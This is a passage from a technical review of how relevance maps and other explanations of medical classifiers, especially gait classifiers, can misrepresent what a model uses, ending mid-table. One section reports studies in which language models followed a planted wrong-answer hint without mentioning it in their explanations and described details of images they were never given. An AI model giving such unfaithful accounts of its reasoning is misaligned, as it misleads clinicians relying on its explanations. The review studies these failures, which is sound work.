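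Even a perfectly trained model may give a rare sign little weight. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks whose training examples fall into clusters, each with its own cue. In the simplest case, the final weight of a cue is p × m ÷ (v + p × m²), where p is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the strength of the cue and v is the variation within clusters. If m and v are both 1, a cue found in 90 per cent of examples gets a weight of 0.47 and a cue found in 10 per cent gets 0.09. If the clusters are very tight, with v at 0.01, the weights are almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.91. These weights give the lowest average error, so longer training would not change them, even though the model can still perform poorly for patients with the rarer sign.

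### When more data brings in complex regions

If a network tends to use simple regions, training it on more patients may lead it to use complex ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this should happen. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels, measured in bits. The description includes the rule itself, which is counted once, and the corrections for the rule's errors, which take more bits with every patient. A network should learn the rule that gives the shorter total description.

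Suppose, for illustration, that a rule based on one simple region takes 100 bits to describe and a rule based on a complex pattern takes 1,000, but the complex rule saves half a bit per patient because it makes fewer errors. The complex rule has the lower total only beyond (1,000 − 100) ÷ 0.5 = 1,800 patients. With the few hundred patients typical of a gait study, the network would learn the simple rule. If the complex rule saved only a tenth of a bit per patient, the threshold would rise to 9,000 patients.

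Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low and high numbers. The images also carried a colour, which was easy to learn but unreliable, and a small watermark, which was harder to learn but could be very informative. They estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, calculated where the switches should occur, and trained networks on datasets of increasing size. To see which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time among the test images and measured the loss of accuracy. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

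The networks switched rules gradually, but the theory predicts a sudden change. The calculation also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, whereas a gait classifier would probably combine many overlapping ones. The theory is therefore poorly suited to calculating how many patients a hospital needs for training. It is more useful as a reason to expect that a model trained on a larger sample may use different regions, even if the disease and the network design stay the same.

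More data does not always bring the model closer to clinical reasoning. In one set of experiments, the networks switched from using colour to using the shape of the digit, which is the correct basis for the answer. In another, they started with the shape and later switched to the watermarks, which predicted the label better but would fail in new settings. A clinical counterpart might be a faint pattern left by one hospital's equipment, which a network could learn only from many recordings.

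### Input scaling and the GaitRec study

The numerical range of a signal can also affect whether a network uses it. In a simple linear model, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, and the effect of that change on the output is also proportional to the input. If one signal's values are ten times smaller than another's, the model learns from the smaller signal about a hundred times more slowly, even if both are equally informative.

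Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished how well a feature predicts the class from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They created data with two features, one of which predicted the class correctly 90 per cent of the time, and multiplied the other by a larger number to make it more available. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, to measure only the reliance on a feature beyond what was optimal. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

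A feature's size in the image has a similar effect. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, a standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable. By analogy, a clinical classifier may rely less on a small lesion in a large scan, or a sign that lasts for a few per cent of the gait cycle, than on a weaker difference that covers more of the input.

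The best evidence on scaling in gait analysis comes from Slijepcevic and colleagues. They compared relevance maps with group-difference maps on part of GaitRec, a collection of recordings from an Austrian rehabilitation centre. Their sample contained 62 healthy controls and 132 patients with disorders of the hip (37), knee (52) or ankle (43), such as fractures, torn ligaments or joint replacements. Each person contributed five recordings of the force between foot and floor, measured in three directions under each foot. Each curve had 101 points, so each recording became a row of 606 numbers.

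The researchers trained three kinds of model: a linear support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary between classes; a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network; and a convolutional network like the one in gaitXplorer. They tested each model on people whose recordings were not in its training data. They made the relevance maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the model's output backwards, layer by layer, among the inputs. They set aside two tasks with more than two classes because the models were not accurate enough on them for the explanations to mean much. The four remaining tasks compared healthy controls with all the patients together, or with the hip, knee or ankle patients alone.

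Each model had two versions. One used the forces as a percentage of body weight, so the vertical force had a far larger range than the two horizontal ones. The other used signals that were all rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Without rescaling, almost all the relevance was in the vertical force, although statistical parametric mapping found many significant differences in the horizontal forces. With rescaling, the horizontal forces contained many highly relevant regions, most of which matched the significant differences.

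For the comparison of all patients with controls, the researchers found a correlation between relevance and the size of the group difference along the 606 points of 0.61 without rescaling and 0.73 with it. Squaring these figures shows that the group difference accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in relevance without rescaling and 53 per cent with it, so nearly half the variation had some other source even after rescaling. Because the curves are averages over whole classes, the correlations do not show how well the two kinds of map would agree for an individual patient. The patients also walked more slowly than the controls, so some of the agreement may reflect speed more than injury.

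Rescaling did not significantly change the models' accuracy. To test whether the horizontal forces were necessary, the researchers replaced them with zeros and retrained the models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the support vector machine (SVM), the multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the convolutional network (CNN).

| Controls compared with | SVM, unscaled | MLP, unscaled | CNN, unscaled | SVM, rescaled | MLP, rescaled | CNN, rescaled |
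|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Hip patients | −1.8 | −2.1 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| Knee patients | −1.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Ankle patients | −1.6 | −1.8 | −2.1 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Slijepcevic and colleagues concluded that the rescaled models had learned more regions than they needed, some of them redundant, and suggested that the extra regions might make a model more robust to noise. Because the losses were largest among the knee patients, they added that the horizontal forces probably carry some information of their own. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the sample is too small to establish either. A study of this size can easily miss a loss of five percentage points, which would matter in a clinic.

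Removing the horizontal forces slightly lowered the unscaled models' accuracy in all 12 cases in the table. The average fall was 1.5 points, almost the same as the 1.6 points for the rescaled models. This is hard to reconcile with the relevance maps, because removing the forces should have made no difference if the unscaled models had ignored them entirely. The 12 results share many of the same people, so chance could explain the pattern. It is also possible that the unscaled models used the horizontal forces more than the maps indicated.

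Scaling probably does not explain why the classifier made little use of the ankle in true equinus, because the gaitXplorer team had already rescaled all 14 signals to a common range. The classes the model had to separate are a more plausible explanation.

### The set of classes to be separated

A region can be typical of a disease without helping to choose between the possible diagnoses. Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, illustrate this with sorting pictures of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Fur is good evidence that a picture shows an animal, but it favours none of the four answers. They make the same point with a classifier that sorts heart recordings into heart attack, cardiac arrest and normal. An explanation of the heart attack class on its own marks most of the signal. After they exclude the parts that also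 count towards the other classes, only a stretch in the middle remains.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows that the choice of labels alone can determine whether a network uses a region. Du also combined handwritten digits with photographs, but linked each digit to two kinds of photograph, so that the digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. When the label was the content of the photograph, the network needed both halves. It used the digit to narrow the answer to two possibilities and the photograph to choose between them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 94 for choosing within the pair. Du then reversed the roles so that the simple digits determined the labels, and the score for using the photographs fell to about 1.

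When Du showed the first of these networks dogs with the digit 1, a combination that had never occurred in training, it classified them as cats 99 per cent of the time. It had used the photograph only to choose between the two answers that the digit allowed.

A model may need little more than the straight knee to identify true equinus among the four gait patterns, but it still needs the ankle to distinguish crouch gait from jump gait. This would explain why the ankle had high relevance for crouch gait and low relevance for true equinus in the group's 2023 study.

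A hospital could test this explanation by training a model to separate true equinus from healthy walking. The ankle should then become much more important, because the straight knee would hardly distinguish the class any more. Adding or removing a diagnosis can also change which regions a model uses, so a list of expected regions is comparable with a relevance map only if both refer to the same set of classes.

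### Equally accurate models that use different regions

Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different regions. In the two-region example, the best weights are 2.0 for A and 0 for B, which give an AUC of 0.92. A model that weights A and B equally still reaches 0.91, a difference too small to detect reliably in a test on 50 patients per group.

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so chance can decide which of these solutions a network reaches. In the simplest case, two regions are exact copies. A linear model's predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights, and every training step changes both by the same amount. Suppose the sum has to reach 2.0. If the weights start at 0.5 and −0.3, they end at 1.4 and 0.6. If the starting values are swapped, the final values are swapped too. Both models make the same prediction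 for every patient, but their relevance maps would emphasise different regions.

The GaitRec models behaved somewhat like this. Their accuracies were similar and their maps mostly agreed, but the convolutional network relied most on the peaks of the vertical force, while the other two models had their highest relevance in the first and last 5 per cent of stance. Slijepcevic and colleagues could not tell whether these periods were meaningful, since the forces there are small and easily affected by noise and unsteady balance. *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018), in which the models had to recognise people by their walk, similarly reports that all the models shared some features for a given person, and some models used additional ones.

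Both studies compared different kinds of model, so they do not show how much the maps would change if a team retrained the same network. A team can check this with little effort by training the network from several random starting points and comparing the maps. If an expected region is relevant in some runs but not others, and accuracy stays the same, its absence from any one map means little. If the region is missing from every map, chance is an unlikely cause, and the reason may be redundancy, the choice of classes or the training method.

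## Checking that the relevance map shows what the model uses

The usual explanations for an ignored region, such as redundancy or the choice of classes, apply only if the relevance map is right. The model may use a region that the map fails to show, so developers need to test the map before concluding that the model ignores the region. The gait studies used Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which can each miss a region that the model uses, but for different reasons.

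### How Grad-CAM can lose a region

The last filtering layer of the gaitXplorer network produces 64 feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a dip in a curve, is present at successive positions along the input. Grad-CAM combines them into a relevance map for one class:

1. **Find the gradients.** For every position in every feature map, the gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if the value there rose slightly.
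2. **Average them.** The average gradient over all positions gives each feature map k a single weight, αk.
3. **Add up the weighted maps and drop negative totals.** The relevance at position i is L(i) = max(0, α1 × A1(i) + … + α64 × A64(i)), where Ak(i) is the value of feature map k at that position.

This is the formula in *Grad-CAM* (2016), adapted from images to a row of numbers. The second step, averaging the gradient across positions, does no harm in a network that averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights, because the gradient is then the same at every position. The gaitXplorer network has an extra layer of 512 units between the feature maps and the class scores, so the same pattern can count for a class at one joint and against it at another. If a pattern has a value of 1 at both the ankle and the knee, with a gradient of +2 at the ankle and −2 at the knee,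 the average gradient is zero and the pattern does not appear in the map, although a change at either joint would change the score. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient and would give +2 at the ankle and −2 at the knee. Its developers recommend it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020).

The third step removes regions that count against the class. This matters a lot when there are several classes. The network converts its four class scores into probabilities, so a region can make true equinus more probable just by lowering the scores of the other patterns. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for true equinus, 0.5 for jump gait, and −1.0 each for apparent equinus and crouch gait. The probability of true equinus is 76 per cent. If removing the ankle signal would raise the last two scores to 1.5, that probability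 would fall to 41 per cent. Grad-CAM usually starts from the class score, which is 2.0 in both cases, so the map for true equinus would not highlight the ankle.

This could partly explain the pale ankle curves in gaitXplorer, since a downward-pointing foot mainly helps to rule out those two patterns. Developers could check this by drawing maps for all four classes, or a map of the difference between two class scores.

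### Eighty-seven cells for fourteen curves

A Grad-CAM map cannot show finer detail than the layer it uses. Each filter in the gaitXplorer network covers three neighbouring values and moves two steps at a time. Without padding (extra values added at the ends), a layer with n inputs has (n − 3) ÷ 2 + 1 outputs, rounded down.

| Layer | Positions | Input points that each position covers |
|---|---|---|
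| Input | 1,414 | 1 |
| First filtering layer | 706 | 3 |
| Second | 352 | 7 |
| Third | 175 | 15 |
| Fourth, used for the map | 87 | 31 |

Each of the 87 cells covers almost a third of a gait cycle. Neighbouring cells start 16 points apart, so they overlap. The 14 curves lie end to end in the input, and 25 of the cells straddle a join. The seventh cell, for example, covers the last five points of the first curve and the first 26 of the second. If the model responds to something early in the second curve, some of the relevance can appear at the end of the first curve, which may belong to another joint or plane.

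The software then has to stretch 87 scores over 1,414 points. Because the cells do not quite line up with the input, stretching the scores evenly puts the first cell's score about 7 points too early and the last cell's about 15 points too late.

These errors can move a highlight from late stance into swing. They are too small to hide the ankle in true equinus, because the foot points down for much of stance and four or five cells lie wholly inside each curve. Developers who need a sharper map can apply Grad-CAM to the second layer, where each position covers only seven points, but that layer detects simpler patterns and its maps tend to be noisier.

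### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides the credit

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the GaitRec maps, works back from the class score. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. In its basic form:

R(i) = sum over j of [a(i) × w(i, j) ÷ z(j)] × R(j)

Here a(i) is the output of unit i, w(i, j) is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and z(j) is the sum of the contributions to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 3, and the knee contributed 2 and the ankle 1, the knee receives a relevance of 2 and the ankle 1. Every input point gets its own score, so there are no wide cells. The rule can keep negative contributions, although some versions discard them.

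In a linear model, an input's relevance is its value multiplied by its weight, which can be large even if the input barely distinguishes the classes. Suppose the vertical force at some moment is 100 in a healthy control and 98 in a patient, with a weight of 0.1, and a horizontal force is 2 in the control and 1 in the patient, with a weight of 0.2. Each force changes the score by 0.2 between the two people. But for the control, the vertical force has a relevance of 10 and the horizontal force only 0.4. This may help to explain why the unscaled GaitRec models seemed not to use the horizontal forces but lost a little accuracy without them.

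An input of zero receives no relevance, even if the zero is informative. For example, in signals rescaled to run from 0 to 1, zero can represent the most sharply pointed foot in the dataset.

Both methods can also divide the credit for one sign among several correlated regions. Suppose a straight knee adds 3 points to the model's score from a single region, and another sign adds 3 points from four regions, at 0.75 each. If the relevance map is scaled so that its highest value is 1, the knee gets 1 and each of the other four regions gets 0.25, even though the two signs matter equally.

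The gaitXplorer display would have coloured those four regions as low relevance, because Rind and colleagues set the cut-offs between low, middle and high at one third and two thirds. A score of 0.32 looked the same as zero. The prototype had a cursor that printed the exact score, and an alternative design drew the scores as a continuous area under each curve. Anyone investigating a "missing" region should check the exact scores first.

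Averaging over patients similarly hides regions. If the ankle scores 0.9 in three patients out of ten and zero in the rest, its average is 0.27, so the class map shows low relevance for the ankle even though it determines the result in some cases. gaitXplorer also averaged each child's steps before classification, so a sign that appears in only half the steps is half as large in the model's input.

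### Random weights and a second method

The quickest test of a relevance map is to replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. A random network has learned nothing about gait, so its map should look quite different. If the two maps look similar, they mostly reflect the shape of the input. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2018 and found that some methods were insensitive to the model's weights or to the training labels (recounted in Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026). The check can only disqualify a method, because a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent them.

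The next step is to draw the map with a second method that works differently. For the gait network, layer-wise relevance propagation would complement Grad-CAM well because it doesn't depend on the 87 cells. If the ankle is pale in one map and bright in the other, the mismatch with clinicians' expectations is not yet established. If the maps agree, that is only weak evidence, because two methods can share a fault.

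An explanation method can also rank the same data differently when their position in the input changes. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same stretch of data at the top, middle or bottom of a longer window and filled the rest with noise. They trained the networks on all three arrangements and compared how each explanation method ranked the points in the original stretch. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On data about power demand, rankings from a method called integrated gradients had an average tau of 0.85 with a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step, but 0.06 with a convolutional network. The gait curves always start at the same point of the cycle, so they do not shift in this way. But the order of the 14 signals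 in the input is arbitrary, and developers could change it, retrain several networks and check whether the same signals are still highlighted.

### Replacing a region and watching the output

Occlusion is a more direct test. Developers replace one region of the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. This comes close to the definition of a used region, so they can use it to decide between two maps that disagree. For true equinus, they would replace the ankle curve during stance and see whether the model's probability of true equinus falls.

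The result depends on what replaces the region, since a gap in a joint curve has no natural value. If zero stands for the lowest ankle angle in the dataset, filling the ankle curve with zeros gives every child a sharply pointed foot, which adds the main sign of true equinus instead of removing it. Using the average healthy curve adds evidence of a normal ankle. An ankle curve from another patient is realistic by itself but may be impossible in combination with the first patient's knee curve. It is therefore sensible to try several replacements and trust only the results that hold for most of them.

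Any edit may also disturb the model because the input looks unnatural. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They erased a lesion by filling it with realistic tissue, then used the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the original image. They measured the difference between the model's reactions to the two edits, so a model that reacts to any sign of editing scores zero. In gait analysis, the control could be to edit an equally long stretch of a curve that nobody expects to matter.

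This test can miss redundant regions. If the model needs only the hip or the knee, replacing one of them does not change the output, even though the model uses both. Developers therefore need to replace regions in pairs as well. The 25 regions proposed earlier for the list of expectations form 300 pairs, and testing them all takes little compute for a network of this size.

### Deletion and insertion curves

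Occlusion tests one region, while deletion and insertion curves test the ranking in the whole map. In deletion, developers remove the highest-ranked parts of the input first and plot the model's confidence as they remove more. If the map is faithful, confidence drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts with an empty input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a faithful map gives a large area. Removing parts in random order provides a baseline.

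Poolpol and colleagues applied these tests to a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and kept 116 for testing. The model was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others. This allows attention masking, which removes a patch from the calculation without putting anything in its place. For some of the methods they tested, the table compares attention masking with three ordinary replacements. The figures are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

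| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches were deleted by replacing them with black, all three methods looked about as good as random deletion. The "black" value lay outside the range of intensities in the test images, and the model's confidence probably collapsed because the images had become so unusual, regardless of which patches were missing. When patches were deleted by attention masking instead, the same maps clearly beat random deletion. A hospital that tested only with black patches might have rejected a useful method.

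A convolutional gait network has no equivalent of attention masking. The third column is more encouraging for gait laboratories, because replacement values from within the image's own range also separated the methods from chance. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here despite the theoretical argument in its favour, so the better method may depend on the model.

The ranking also depended on how the test was done. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, but Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better when the researchers counted only the first 30 per cent of deletions. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. A map that is not specific to a class may therefore be of little use for explaining why the model chose one diagnosis over another. The researchers tested only one model, which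 was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

A relevance map can have good curves and still miss the ankle in one class, because the curves summarise the ranking over many patients. Occluding a particular region gives better evidence in a dispute about that region.

### An audit of chest X-ray heatmaps

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. Developers often explain their answers with heatmaps of attention, the internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each image patch. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested such heatmaps on chest X-rays. They examined three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and three other vision-language models, with two conventional X-ray classifiers for comparison. There were three main tests:

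- **Boxes.** On 637 images, they measured how much attention fell inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding, and compared this with boxes in the wrong place.
- **Outlines.** On 643 images, they measured how much of the heatmap lay inside a radiologist's exact outline of the finding, and compared this with shuffled heatmaps.
- **Occlusion.** They greyed out each patch in turn, usually 256 per image, and correlated the effect on the answer with the attention to that patch.

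| Model | Boxes | Outlines | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, three versions | Failed: in the original version, 3.7% of attention in the true box and 4.2 to 5.2% in the wrong ones | Better than shuffled with some methods, but at most 21.4% inside | Failed: correlations of −0.05 to −0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL | No result reported | Failed: the peak never fell inside | Failed: −0.12 |
| LLaVA-RAD | Failed: 1.2% in the true box | Failed: the peak fell inside in 0.2% of cases | +0.14, but the model hardly used the image |
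| CheXagent | No attention map available | No attention map available | Hiding the finding mattered on one dataset but not clearly on another |
| Two X-ray classifiers, with Grad-CAM | No result reported | Passed: better than shuffled on every measure | No correlation reported |

A single test is not enough. LLaVA-RAD's attention correlated positively with the effect of occlusion, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so there was almost no effect to correlate with. The other models' negative correlations were small, and MedGemma's were slightly positive on another dataset, at 0.05 to 0.06. It is therefore safer to conclude that attention was nearly unrelated to what the models used than that it pointed to the wrong places.

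The classifiers are weaker evidence that the tests can detect a good map than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest. One classifier placed 20.9 per cent of its heatmap inside the outlines, slightly less than the best MedGemma map. In an insertion test, its map scored only 0.024 above random order. The vision-language models' differences from random order were no larger, although the classifier's was statistically significant. The audit gives good reason to distrust attention heatmaps from the vision-language models, but it does not show that Grad-CAM maps of classifiers are faithful.

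### Whether written reasons name what the model used

Language models can also explain a diagnosis in words, and these explanations can fail in the same two ways as a relevance map. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not.

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is unsound by deleting a finding it cites from the question and asking again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models this way on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and only 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of 2025 by deleting single reasoning steps, and about 10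 per cent of the deletions changed the answer.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A model may use them all and still answer correctly when one is missing, just as it may use both hip and knee. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21 per cent) than when it had been wrong (40 per cent). They suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts. Redundant clues would produce the same pattern, since questions with many clues are easier. Unstable answers would too, since they may change by chance after a deletion.

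The evidence that the models' explanations are incomplete is harder to dismiss. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong answer, and the three models followed it in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third, Claude 4.1 Opus, mentioned it about half the time.

However, a model's answer often depends on its written reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or the size of a lesion, in the reasoning that two medical vision-language models had written about an image. They then had each model continue from the altered text as if the model had written it. The answer followed the change in 73.5 per cent of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6 per cent for MedGemma. This doesn't establish that the reasoning depends on the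 image.

A model's explanation sometimes has no connection with the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without supplying any, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. Gurram and colleagues asked nine newer commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, yes-or-no questions. None reported a finding on a blank grey image, but they reported the lesion on 41 to 62 per cent of the images from which the researchers had erased it. Although some erasures may have left traces of disease, the rate was still 43 per cent on 20 images that specialists had accepted as clean. The researchers scored only the answers, but any explanation that cited an erased lesion would have been false.

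A model can give a correct answer with reasons that contradict it. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammogram whose correct category was 0, meaning the patient needs further imaging. One small model chose category 0 but described the breast as normal, which is category 1. Another gave the same description and chose category 1, which was wrong but consistent with its description.

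Clinicians can test a model's written explanation much as they would a relevance map. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) proposes masking the part of the image that a written claim refers to and checking whether the model repeats the claim. The method fills the masked area with black pixels, but the breast MRI results are a reason to try other replacements too.

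### Scoring named regions with GRAIL

Most relevance maps for time series score single points, but clinicians think in regions. A cardiologist reads a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a P wave, a QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract) and a T wave. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores these named regions directly. If the model also receives patient details such as age and sex, the method scores them on the same scale.

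GRAIL adds regions and details in many different orders and averages how much the model's output changes when each one is added. This average is called a Shapley value, and GRAIL uses a version called the Owen value that keeps the features of one region together. This handles redundancy better than replacing single regions. If either of two regions is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, replacing one changes nothing, but GRAIL gives each a score of 0.5.

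Until a region is added, GRAIL fills it with a newly generated, plausible curve that connects smoothly with the rest of the signal, rather than a flat line or noise. This avoids some of the problems with black patches.

To test faithfulness, Menadjiev and colleagues correlated each region's score with the effect of removing it. On 100 ECG examples, GRAIL's correlation was 0.83 when regions were replaced with newly generated curves, compared with 0.66 for the best of 12 other methods. This test favours GRAIL, which removes regions in the same way. When regions were removed more simply, GRAIL fell to 0.37 and several older methods did better, with the best reaching 0.52. GRAIL's advantage is therefore real only if the generated curves are a good substitute for a missing region, and the researchers found that the generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate.

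One model detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, which cardiologists look for mainly in the QRS complex. Across 40 examples, age had an average score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and ranked first in 62.5 per cent of them. An ordinary relevance map of the ECG would have shown a modest highlight on the QRS complex but not the role of age, because age does not appear on the curve.

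The full calculation took about 18 seconds per heartbeat. A faster version needs roughly a thousandth of the computation but is less faithful. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help clinicians, and they did not try gait data. But the idea would suit a gait laboratory, because the map could use the same 25 regions as the clinicians' list, and each score would cover only one curve.

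## Testing whether an ignored region matters

After confirming that a model makes little use of an expected region, developers still need to know whether patients are worse off as a result. Three experiments help answer this, but they test different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

Occluding the region shows whether this particular model uses it, without any retraining. Researchers can test whether the region adds information to the rest of the input by removing it from all the data, training a new model and comparing the two models on the same test patients. They can test whether the region is enough by itself by training a model on that region alone.

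These tests can give very different results on the same data. In the earlier two-region example, the best classifier gives region B no weight, so occluding B does not change its output. A second classifier weights A and B equally and has an AUC of 0.91. It depends heavily on B, and its AUC falls to about 0.81 when developers replace each patient's B value with that of a randomly chosen patient. But B adds no predictive information beyond A, and a new model trained without B reaches 0.92. A model trained on B alone reaches 0.87.

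| Does occluding the region change the output? | Does accuracy fall after removal and retraining? | Does the region predict the class by itself? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The region is redundant, or the training method neglects it. |
| No | No | No | The region carries little information about this set of classes. |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The results conflict, so the team should repeat both tests. |
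| Yes | No | Yes | The model uses the region but could manage without it. |
| Yes | No | No | The model may have learned noise, or may be reacting to an unnatural edit. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The region adds information, and the model uses it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The region helps only in combination with others, as a suppressor does. |

The results in the third row conflict because a model that ignores a region achieves its accuracy without it, so a model retrained without the region should be able to match that accuracy. If accuracy falls, the occlusion test may have missed the model's use of the region, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Developers can try other replacement values, occlude regions in pairs and retrain from several random starting points.

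The first row is the usual result for a mismatch, but it leaves the main question open because both models use the same training method. If that method fails to learn from a region when it is present, removing the region does not lower accuracy. In Shah and colleagues' artificial data, for example, removing the more reliable complex features would hardly have changed the networks' accuracy, because the networks were not using them.

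Developers can check whether a model is missing useful information by training a different type of model on the full input, or by adding the score of a model trained only on the ignored region to the original model's score. If either step improves accuracy on new patients, the original model left information unused.

### What the cerebral palsy study removed

The Austrian group's 2023 study trained several types of model on different parts of the gait data. Slijepčević reports the results for four sets of input:

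- all 13 signals, made up of ten joint angles and three forces
- the ten joint angles
- the sagittal knee and ankle angles
- the three forces

The models included a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects earlier errors. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over five rounds of testing. Always choosing the most common class, true equinus, would be right for 34.4 per cent of legs.

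| Model | All 13 signals | Ten joint angles | Knee and ankle | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | At least 92.9 | At least 92.9 | 93.4 | 42.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 91.4 | 91.2 | 92.0 | Not given |
| Convolutional network | Below 86.6 | Below 86.6 | 86.6 | 47.2 |
| Support vector machine | 75.5 | 72.3 | 78.8 | Not given |

The random forest did as well with two signals as with 13. This is not very surprising, because the rules that produced the labels use only the knee and ankle angles, so no other signal could add much once a model has both. If clinicians had labelled the legs from their overall impression, the hip or pelvis might have contributed more.

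The convolutional network did better with two signals than with all of them, so, as in Şirin and colleagues' texture tasks, the network trained on the full input used the information in those two less well than it could have. Even with those two signals, it was about seven percentage points less accurate than the random forest. Slijepčević attributes the gap to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small training sample. The network was therefore missing usable information, but these figures do not show whether that information was in the ankle.

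None of the four sets left out the ankle while keeping the knee, so the study did not test its best-known mismatch. That test would be to retrain the network without the ankle and count the errors for true equinus.

### Relevance in the four gait patterns

The study's relevance maps show how the highlighted regions varied by class. The maps below come from a convolutional network trained on the ten joint angles, and all the regions listed are in the sagittal plane.

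| Gait pattern | Legs | Regions with the highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| True equinus | 129 | Hip and knee during stance |
| Jump gait | 72 | Knee during swing, and either the middle or the two ends of the hip curve |
| Apparent equinus | 92 | Ankle during stance, knee during swing, and both ends of the hip curve |
| Crouch gait | 82 | Ankle during stance, knee during swing, and both ends of the hip curve |

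The hip was highly relevant in every class, but models without it were at least as accurate, so the network probably uses the hip but does not need it. In jump gait, the network seems to have relied on different parts of the hip curve for different legs, a difference that a class average would have obscured.

Relevance also changed when the researchers trained a network on the knee and ankle signals alone. The ankle's relevance fell and shifted towards the swing phase, while the knee's shifted towards stance. Removing the other 11 signals did not make the network rely more on the ankle during stance, the region clinicians expected it to use.

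These maps warrant some caution. The researchers trained several networks and presented this one because its explanations were the most satisfactory, and selecting a network this way favours plausible maps. The maps also cover legs from the training data, so they are better evidence of what the network learned than of how it handles new patients.

### Why average accuracy cannot settle the matter

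Two regions can be redundant in most patients but differ in a few discordant patients, who show one sign without the other. These patients are too few to have much influence on an average.

In an invented example, a hospital tests a model on 200 legs with true equinus. In 180 of them the foot points down and the knee is straight, but the other 20 show only the ankle sign. The model relies on the knee. Sensitivity is the share of true equinus legs that the model recognises.

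| Legs with true equinus | Number | Recognised | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 180 | 171 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
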